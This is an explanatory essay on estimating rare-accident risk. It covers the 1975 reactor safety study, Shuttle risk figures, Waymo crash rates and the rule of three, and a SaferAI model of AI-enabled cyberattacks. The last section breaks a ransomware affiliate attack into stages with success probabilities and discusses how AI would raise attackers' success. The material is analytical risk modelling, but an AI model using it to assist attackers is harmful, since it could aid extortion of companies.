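Earlier attempts to estimate that probability had gone badly. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an estimate that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. It polled experts on the likelihood and put it at about 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. For an update in the mid-1960s, a contractor used sparse operating data to estimate that the chance of a major accident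 was at most 1 in 500 per year of operation. Another estimate, which mixed judgment with failure data, ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The highest and lowest of these figures differ by a factor of 20 trillion. The AEC's staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

Manufacturers had an interest in low risk estimates. General Electric put the chance of a failed emergency shutdown at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while the AEC's staff thought 1 in 1,000 was reasonable. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the AEC, complained of "fake probabilities". An analyst can easily arrive at figures this small by treating the failures of backup systems as unrelated. If five backups each fail once in 1,000 tries, the chance that all five fail is then 1 in a quadrillion. But backups can share a manufacturing defect that disables them all at once, and a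 shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor.

### Fault trees and event trees

In 1972 the AEC nevertheless recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to estimate the risk. Hanauer, who met him to plan the work, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975, report number WASH-1400) took about 60 people, three years and $4 million.

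The field was young. About fifty commercial plants were running in the United States, and reactors of the relevant types had accumulated some 200 reactor-years without a core melting. By the 3/*T* rule of thumb, this record ruled out only meltdown rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor per year. Rasmussen's team therefore estimated the risk from the parts of an accident, since pumps, valves and generators had failed many times, in chemical works and coal-fired plants as well as nuclear ones. The team split an accident into steps, gave each a probability and combined them, a method that became known as probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

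A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to its causes. In one of the team's illustrations, a plant's safety systems lose power if they lose either the alternating current that drives them or the direct current that controls them. If each has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is about 0.002. The alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators both fail. The team gave no figures for that level, but suppose that the grid fails with probability 0.02 and the diesels with probability 0.05. If the two failures are unrelated, then

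$$P(\text{power fails}) \approx (0.02 \times 0.05) + 0.001 = 0.002$$

Analysts add where one cause is enough and multiply where several must coincide. They continue downwards until they reach parts with known failure rates.

An event tree runs forward from an initial mishap. Suppose that a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and that the emergency cooling, when it has power, fails 5 times in 1,000. (These figures are invented too.) Without power the cooling cannot run at all, so there are three possible outcomes:

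| After the pipe breaks | Chance per reactor-year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power works, cooling works | 0.001 × 0.998 × 0.995 ≈ 993 in a million | No melt |
| Power works, cooling fails | 0.001 × 0.998 × 0.005 ≈ 5 in a million | Core melts |
| Power fails | 0.001 × 0.002 = 2 in a million | Core melts |

The chance of a melt by this route is 7 in a million, or about 1 in 143,000. Suppose that whatever cuts off the grid often damages the diesels too, so that they fail half the time when the grid is down. The chance of losing power then rises from 0.002 to 0.011, and the chance of a melt more than doubles, to 16 in a million. Engineers call failures with a shared cause common mode failures, and Rasmussen's team considered them the most uncertain part of its work.

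The real trees contained thousands of accident sequences, and the team calculated the consequences for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population. It estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The most likely melt would kill nobody, and the chance of 1,000 or more early deaths was 1 in 100 million. The failure rates of individual components were generally uncertain by a factor of 10 to 100, so the team used Monte Carlo simulation to work out how uncertain the system failure rates were. Where measured failure rates for whole systems existed, the team's estimates closely matched them.

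The method also gave a much higher chance of a core melt than experts had assumed. In May 1973, before doing much of the fault-tree work, Rasmussen gave the AEC a figure of 1 in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. The 1974 draft put the chance of any core melt at 1 in 17,000. Most melts would not have serious health effects, so the two figures describe different events, but experts had thought of the meltdown itself as a one-in-a-million event. They had also worried mainly about huge pipe breaks and burst reactor vessels, but according to Wellock, the team found that more of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause.

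### The reviews and Three Mile Island

The AEC's general manager hoped that the study would "bury" the 1957 estimate, and almost a year before the draft appeared, Rasmussen told Congress that he expected the results to be fairly favourable to nuclear power. The executive summary estimated a 1 in a million chance per year that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people, the same as the chance of a meteorite doing so, but its charts counted only early deaths. A later table shows that an accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor-year would also cause about 170 cancers a year, mostly over the following few decades, or several thousand in total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since written that the team presented its low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty".

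Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the regulator asked an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. The group reported its conclusions in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary, the group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the team had greatly understated its margins of error. The group also complained that the team had evaded some valid criticism and written so unclearly that reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning. But it considered fault and event trees, with adequate data, the best available tool for estimating accident probabilities, according to the *TMI-2 Reports Summary*. Interviewed for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that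 the team's findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

The width of the margin of error matters a great deal. A factor of 5 either way around 1 in 20,000 gives a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000, while a factor of 50 gives a range from 1 in 400 to 1 in a million. With 100 reactors running, an annual rate of 1 in 400 per reactor means a meltdown every four years on average, and a rate of 1 in a million means one every 10,000 years.

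Other reviewers thought they could tell whether the team had estimated the risk too high or too low, but they disagreed with one another. Muntzing, in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, reported that the AEC's regulatory staff found parts of the consequence calculations too optimistic, though they agreed that the overall risk was very low. Science Applications, Inc., which had worked on the study, concluded in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the team's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow.

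In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. Ten weeks later, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The accident, a small leak made worse by human error, was the kind to expect from the study's ranking of dangers.

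The Three Mile Island accident restored the study's reputation, but regulators did not immediately start basing their decisions on numbers. Heising (1980) noted that they recommended many changes after the accident without calculating how much safety each would add. In 1986 the regulator adopted safety goals, one of which is that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people nearby already face. The study's executive summary put that risk at 1 in 1,600 a year for the average American in 1969, so the limit would be about 1 in 1.6 million a year. Because nobody can observe such a low rate directly, the regulator also uses a benchmark closer to what engineers can analyse, a core damage frequency of no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

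In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft of an improved study of five plants, and this time it ordered a peer review. The commission still does not decide by probabilities alone and describes its approach as a combination of numbers and engineering judgment. Decades of practice did not remove every bad assumption. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has objected that plant risk studies assume that ageing does no damage, that reactor vessels never fail and that workers make far fewer mistakes than they do.

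### Fifty years of reactor experience

The United States has averaged somewhat over 90 operating reactors in the fifty years since the study, or roughly 4,500 reactor-years. Worldwide, reactors of the same two general types have run for very roughly 15,000 reactor-years.

| Operating record | Melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | Melts that happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States since 1975, about 4,500 reactor-years | 0.2 | 1 |
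| Same types worldwide, about 15,000 reactor-years | 0.75 | 4, in 2 accidents |

The worldwide row includes Three Mile Island and the three cores that melted at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. It leaves out Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor of a different design.

One core melt in 4,500 reactor-years is compatible, at 90 percent confidence, with any constant rate between about 1 in 950 and 1 in 88,000 reactor-years. The team's estimate of 1 in 20,000 and the regulator's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 both fall within this range. The old one-in-a-million figure does not, because at that rate the chance of seeing even one melt would have been less than half a percent. The team's estimate therefore fits the record better than the guess it replaced, but half a century of operation has not shown whether it was accurate to within a factor of ten. The comparison is also imperfect because owners changed their plants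 after Three Mile Island, and the rate has probably fallen since 1975.

Fukushima illustrates the common mode problem. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its diesel generators. If we count four separate melts worldwide, the estimate of 1 in 20,000 looks much too low, because it puts the chance of that many below 1 percent. If we count two accidents instead, the chance of at least that many is about 17 percent, which is unremarkable. Rasmussen's team did analyse earthquakes and floods, but for two American plants, whose risks differ from those of a Japanese site exposed to tsunamis.

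### The Space Shuttle's two estimates

NASA had helped develop the techniques that Rasmussen's team used, but its managers did not use them to produce their best-known risk figure for the Space Shuttle. After the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 per flight to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the lower ones. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one.

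The engineers' figure had some basis in experience. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that with mature designs and careful inspection the rate might fall below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew. They argued that a vehicle with people aboard necessarily had a chance of success very close to 100 percent, treating a requirement as evidence that they had met it.

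NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about 39 percent. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about 1 in a million.

The managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster was probably worse than no estimate. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and managers took each safe return as a sign that the damage was tolerable. Anyone who believed the estimate had little reason to ground the Shuttle because of a damaged seal. The managers also had not derived their number step by step, so critics could reject it but could not point to a step that was wrong. Rasmussen's estimate may also have been off, by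 a factor of ten, but reviewers could identify the failure rates or assumptions about shared causes of failure that they doubted.

### How far the precedent reaches

SaferAI cites the reactor study as a precedent for its models of AI-enabled cyberattacks, but a reactor is easier to analyse than a general-purpose AI model. Rasmussen's team could not prove that it had found every route to disaster, but it knew where the radioactive material was, that a large release required the fuel to melt, and what physical conditions melt fuel. These facts limited the search. An AI model can contribute to harm through fraud, hacking, bad medical advice or a biased hiring decision, and no single physical event has to happen first. Jackson and colleagues note that a language model may also produce a wrong answer that looks right. They describe an adaptation of PRA to AI that traces paths from a model's abilities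 to harms. It gives bands of risk, with the assumptions written down, because there are no failure records from which to calculate exact probabilities.

The lack of failure records may be the bigger problem. The reactor trees ended in parts such as pumps and valves, which had failed thousands of times elsewhere, and a language model has no such parts. Testers can measure how often a model completes a task, but that differs from how often people use it to cause harm, and the next model has to be measured again. Many of the lowest branches of an AI tree therefore rely on specialists' judgment. The tree can keep the specialists' assumptions consistent and show where they disagree, but it can't provide the evidence they lack. If an analyst multiplies ten guesses that are all too high or all too low, the result will be much further off than any one of them.

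The reactor study is weakest as a precedent for quantifying AI risk where an adversary is involved. Many people asked Rasmussen's team to include sabotage, but it declined to give a probability because it found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would attempt it. Unlike a faulty valve, an attacker looks for the weakest point in the plant and changes approach after a failed attempt. Misuse of AI, which includes fraud, hacking and making weapons, is closer to sabotage than to equipment failure. For these risks, the study is a precedent for not giving a probability. Analysts may do better where attacks are frequent enough to count, as with fraud, but the reactor study isn't evidence that they will.

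There is also less time to estimate AI risk. Rasmussen's team thought its results should not be applied to more than 100 reactors or for longer than about five years, because later plants would probably be safer. Its study took three years, and an AI developer may release several models in that time. The improved version of the study came fourteen years later. Nuclear regulators also never relied on the trees alone. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation and the three other industries they surveyed all combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events, such as a barrier that must hold under specified conditions. Developers can't yet give such guarantees for AI models because they don't understand the internal workings well enough, so there would be less to limit the damage if an AI risk estimate were wrong.

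These differences make it misleading to compare an AI estimate directly with a reactor estimate, but they don't show that the AI estimate is useless. Lewis's group could not say whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but it could show that the stated margins were too narrow because the team that made the estimate had written down its assumptions. The ranking of dangers was also more reliable than the total. If the estimate for every accident sequence is ten times too low, the total is badly wrong, but an engineer still knows which sequence to work on first because their order is unchanged. Errors in AI estimates will probably be less uniform, which would make the ranking less reliable. A developer could still learn, for example, that its estimate depends almost entirely on how many users get past a filter, and then test the filter.

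Critics could do this work because they had the trees, the data and an independent regulator willing to commission a hostile review. Even so, the regulator took three years to disown the summary. Releasing AI risk estimates early and iterating on them, as Karnofsky suggests, would need similar conditions, since outsiders can't correct an estimate if the company publishes only a revised total each year. A developer with a rough estimate could start by publishing the steps, the inputs and a wide range for each. It could wait to publish a single total, and above all a comparison with risks such as meteorites, until reviewers had checked the steps and inputs.

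## Driverless cars: AI risk counted from miles and crashes

Car crashes are common enough to count directly, whereas Rasmussen's team had to estimate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, because no reactor of the relevant types had melted down. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis driven by software, with no human at the wheel. People can measure this AI risk from outcomes, in crashes per mile.

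### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles there without a human driver.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
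| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The ranges come from a standard calculation on those counts that treats the human rate as exactly known. The range for serious crashes is the widest because it depends on only three crashes. Two more would have lowered the reduction from 95 to 91 percent.

Waymo's own researchers also wrote the newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. According to Waymo's summary, the cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. The figures for June 2026, which cover almost five times as many miles, are 93 and 96 percent. The reduction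 is much smaller, at 48 percent, for injury crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include human drivers hitting its cars from behind.

### Which human drivers?

The size of the reduction depends on the human rate used for comparison. Waymo's researchers calculate that rate from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

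They also correct for unreported crashes. A federal study estimated that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, whereas Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

A less obvious source of error is the unit. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo counts every crash involving one of its cars, so the matching human figure is the number of crashed vehicles per mile. In the United States in 2022, there were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes. Comparing Waymo with the crash figure would make its rate look about 1.7 times as high relative to human drivers as it should.

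The researchers still can't adjust for the time of day because they lack hourly mileage for human drivers. The human rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo is compared with people as they actually drive, which is an easier standard than a sober and attentive driver. Waymo's cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This probably explains only a small part of the result, since crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82 percent, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

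### Independent checks

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They removed trivial crashes from Waymo's total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. To do this, they read each incident report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and company branding. They judged that 78 percent of the incidents in their sample, which included other companies' cars, would not have been reported.

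This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction is 68 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the reduction is 81 percent, with an interval of 68 to 89 percent.

The two methods produce very different rates but similar ratios. Waymo estimates 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for its own cars. Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.49 and 0.28. By both estimates, Waymo's rate is a little under a fifth of the human rate, even though the studies cover different periods and define a crash differently. Combining Waymo's rate from one study with the human rate from the other would give a badly wrong ratio.

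The agreement is weaker for single cities. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes of all severities than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin. But the Austin result is based on two crashes, and Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there with 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

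Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims for Waymo's driverless cars, over 25 million miles, with those for human-driven cars. They found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury. Compared only with recent human-driven models, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

None of these checks is fully independent, because they all use Waymo's mileage. American regulators require companies to report crashes but not miles. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable driverless crashes by Cruise, a former competitor that stopped driverless operations in 2023, but could not calculate a rate to compare with Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types across all companies, but it therefore cannot show how often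 they crash. If companies can choose whether to publish their mileage, those with good records have more reason to do so, and the public figures may make the industry look safer than it is.

### The rule of three

Deaths are much harder to count than injuries because they are so rare. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles. To see how much this proves, suppose that a system fails with the same probability *p* on every trial and that the trials are independent. The chance that it completes *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a value of *p* would make such a clean record less than 5 percent likely, we can reject it with 95 percent confidence. The largest value we can't reject satisfies

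$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the same rule of three applied earlier to accident-free years. xAI promised that its model would answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. To show this, a tester needs only about 60 representative queries without a failure.

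For Waymo's 50 million miles without a fatal crash, the rule gives an upper limit of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in about 2.2, so Waymo's true rate could be nearly three times the human one. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have had about a one in three chance of driving those miles without a fatal crash.

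In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. The American rate was then 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, the cars would need about 435 million miles. Estimating their death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

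| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

The first two rates are Waymo's benchmarks and the third is Kalra and Paddock's national figure. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving before releasing the cars to the public.

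They were right about "before", because Waymo's cars have driven most of their nearly 275 million miles as a commercial service, among people who had not agreed to take part in a test. The total was just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), so the cars added about 50 million in the next three months. Even now, the public comparison doesn't settle whether they cause fewer deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It includes them among the serious crashes, so at most three of the crashes it counted there were fatal.

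### Software that must almost never fail

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is far stricter. By the rule of three, engineers would need 3 billion test hours without such a failure to show that they had met the limit. That would take about 340,000 years with one aircraft flying around the clock, or 34 years with 10,000.

Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They took an even stricter requirement, a one in a billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight, and calculated that one copy of the software would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

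Developers fix each fault they find, and Butler and Finelli considered whether the improvement with each fix could predict the final failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over six fixes. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement. But each fault is rarer than the one before, so testers would need hundreds of thousands of years to find the last one.

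Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written programs and combining their outputs by vote. As with a reactor's backup systems, this helps much less if the failures have a shared cause, and programmers working separately may still make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can rule out shared mistakes at such low failure rates.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made a similar case about the limits of what engineers can demonstrate. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later described the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". Software may still be safe when engineers can't demonstrate it. A program may fail less than once in a billion hours, but engineers can't use its test record to distinguish it from one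 that fails a thousand times as often.

### What the count depends on

Counting works for Waymo's injury crashes because they are frequent and the company publishes the miles its cars drive. People also broadly agree on what counts as harm, and police were recording crash injuries long before driverless cars existed. Those records provide a human baseline, which most other uses of AI lack. Even so, three specialists had to read hundreds of accident reports to decide which incidents counted as crashes.

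Waymo also keeps changing its cars. It combines the miles from all versions of its software and hardware because, it argues, splitting them would weaken the statistics. This can hide a recent deterioration. If the injury rate had doubled in the three months to June 2026, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82 to about 79 percent. The argument against splitting has also weakened as the fleet has grown. Human drivers would have had almost 190 injury crashes over 50 million miles, so Waymo could now check its injury rate every quarter. Over the same distance, they would have had only about ten serious crashes and, at the national rate, about half a death, so Waymo would probably replace a version before anyone could measure its death rate.

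The averages also don't capture the risk of running identical software in every car. A faulty update could affect all Waymo cars on the same day, whereas human drivers' lapses of attention are mostly independent of each other. The rule of three assumes independent trials, and millions of safe miles on the old version provide little evidence of how likely such an update is.

The evidence is also weaker for new places. The published comparison includes no appreciable snow and excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles so far. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to cities Waymo has yet to enter. Human crash rates also vary widely between places. In Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo has 0.67 and 0.86. Most of the difference between Waymo's 90 percent reduction in San Francisco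 and its 65 percent reduction in Los Angeles therefore comes from the difference in human crash rates.

A rate per mile also leaves out how many miles people travel. If every driverless taxi ride replaces an equally long human drive, injury crashes on those trips fall by about 82 percent. But a ride that replaces a train journey or a walk adds some crash risk, however safe the car is. The growth in total driving that would cancel the benefit therefore depends on how much human driving the cars replace, so Waymo's claim that it would take growth of over 80 percent doesn't follow from its rates.

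Waymo supplements the count of deaths with simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar kinds of crash, but it can't reveal new kinds that only a computer would cause.

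Waymo uses tests and a written safety argument to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It uses the crash count only afterwards, to check whether that process worked. Society can tolerate learning from outcomes in this way when one failure usually injures a few people at most, but not with AI-assisted biological attacks, where assessors need an estimate before there are any outcomes to count.

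## AI-enabled cyberattacks: nine models that estimate losses in dollars

Cyberattacks happen every day, but they are much harder to count than car crashes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation, some never notice the attack, and criminals have no reason to report failed attacks. An assessor can therefore find figures for some losses but hardly any for attempts.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) worked around this gap in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, much as Rasmussen's team had done with reactors. The group, led by SaferAI, split nine kinds of attack into steps and estimated how often attackers get through each step without AI. They then asked human specialists, and a language model simulating them, how AI would change these figures. This gave an expected annual loss in dollars for each kind of attack.

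### From attackers to dollars

The calculation is the same as in the invented fraud example, except that it splits the success rate into steps. With *N* attackers, *A* attempts each a year, a probability *p* of getting through each step and damage *D* per success, the expected yearly loss is

$$L = N \times A \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k) \times D$$

If 20 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 1 attempt in 10 gets through every step, and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI then raises the number of groups by 20 percent, the attempts per group by 50 percent, the success rate by 50 percent and the damage per success by 10 percent, the loss grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.1, or 2.97. Because the increases multiply, four moderate changes nearly triple the expected loss, to $297 million a year.

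An analyst can also work out how much each factor contributed to the increase by using logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In this example, the attempts and the success rate each account for 37 percent of the increase, the number of groups for 17 percent and the damage for 9 percent. A bank or a police force could use such a breakdown to decide which factors to work on.

Murray and colleagues chose their scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. The table lists the nine they kept and the direction in which they estimate the best AI of late 2025 would change the expected loss.

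| Attack | Attacker | Expected loss with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting invoice payments through phishing | Lone amateur with up to $1,000 | Higher (largest increase) |
| Stealing data with bought passwords, then extortion | One to three people with about $10,000 | Higher |
| Phishing for logins to sell | One to three people with about $10,000 | Higher |
| Flooding a company's website with traffic | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Higher |
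| Ransomware against a smaller company | About ten professionals with about $1 million | Higher |
| Ransomware against a large company | About ten professionals with about $1 million | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | State-level institution | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large power company | State-level institution | Higher |
| Espionage against an arms maker | Top unit of a leading state | Lower |

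The increase in seven of the nine scenarios can't be generalized to all cyberattacks, because the team kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers more than negligible help. They also often had to narrow a scenario to make it easier to estimate, so adding up the nine losses would not give the total risk from AI-enabled hacking.

The modelers measured all harm in dollars for simplicity, while acknowledging that attacks can also cause psychological and physical harm and even death. One real case behind the data-theft scenario is the breach at Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, after which the hacker blackmailed patients. The provider's financial loss leaves out most of what those patients suffered. Dollars are a reasonable unit for ransomware against a logistics company, but they don't capture every kind of harm even within this one domain.

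### One ransomware attack without AI

The team published its full working for ransomware against a smaller company, with 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The attackers are affiliates, meaning criminals who rent ransomware from a larger gang. They break in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copy the company's files, encrypt the originals, and demand money both to unlock the files and to keep them secret.

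Nobody has counted the groups that carry out this exact attack, so Murray and colleagues estimated the number from a count of ransomware affiliates. They assumed that eight ransomware gangs have 700 affiliates between them, that about 200 of these are ten-person groups, and that 40 percent of those groups target companies of this size, which leaves 80. Published surveys suggested that 40 percent of attacks use a second form of extortion and that 29 percent start by exploiting a software flaw, which leaves about 10 groups, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 40. Other sources they cite report stolen data in 83 to 96 percent of ransomware cases, and using those figures instead of 40 percent would have at least doubled the count.

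Attempts are even harder to estimate. One survey gives 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. If about 3,000 people work as affiliates, each would have made more than 400 attempts a day, so the survey must be counting something like individual emails or automatic scans. The team needed the number of times a group actually tries to exploit a flaw, and calculated it in three ways. They estimated that a group could manage 150 attempts a year based on the working days each attack takes. The number of known victims implied 350, and the income a group would need to stay motivated implied 400. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

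The figure of 350 attempts a year seems to contain a mistake. The team starts from three or four successful attacks per person per year, assumes that 1 attempt in 10 succeeds, and multiplies by ten people. But most of the counts behind the figure are successes per affiliate, and elsewhere the team treats an affiliate as a whole group. If the counts are per group, multiplying by ten is unnecessary and the result is 35 attempts a year, which is below the team's range. A ten-person group probably attacks more often than the average affiliate, so the right figure may be between 35 and 350. Readers can find such errors because this team, like the reactor study's, published its working.

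For the attack itself, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics. They kept the tactics whose failure would sink the attack. They treated two kinds of preparation, scanning for targets and acquiring tools, as certain to succeed and estimated the rest:

| Step | Most likely chance of success | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
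| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather valuable files | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the originals | 80% | 60–90% |
| Get paid | 30% | 15–50% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4 percent chance that the attack works technically and a 1.9 percent chance that the victim also pays. If 10 groups make 200 attempts each, they hit about 128 companies and collect 38 ransoms a year. At the $100,000 that attackers seek on average, the ransoms total $3.8 million, and recovery costs for all 128 companies add to that. The team cites estimates of total cybercrime losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so this scenario accounts for a very small share.

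The damage figures are also questionable. In the survey cited for them, companies of this size paid an average ransom of $330,000, but the average demand was $109,000. Victims don't normally pay three times the demand, so either the two figures describe different groups of companies or someone swapped them.

### Nine specialists and a simulated panel

To estimate what AI adds, the team needed a measure of its hacking ability. They considered more than twenty tests and chose two. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and the fastest human team's time on each one roughly indicates its difficulty. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid a reward. The specialists estimated each factor in the formula, assuming that criminals have an AI that can solve every exercise up to a given difficulty.

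This is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting estimates from specialists. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each round called for 50 sets of estimates per person, one for each of ten factors at each of five difficulty levels. A set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. After the first round, the experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. They did this for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies.

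The experts' discussion helps explain why the numbers differ. Some argued that technical skill is not the main barrier to becoming an attacker. LockBit, once the most active ransomware gang, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and AI doesn't supply the money or the reputation. Others thought that newcomers could do without a gang by reusing old ransomware code. Many doubted that success in a hacking exercise is evidence of the negotiating skill needed to get paid.

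The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of a ransom, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the assumed AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, while the number of attackers has no such limit. To save time, the team didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85 percent of the time. The remaining six steps have a combined success rate of about 3 percent, so even an AI that made all six certain to succeed could raise that rate only about thirtyfold.

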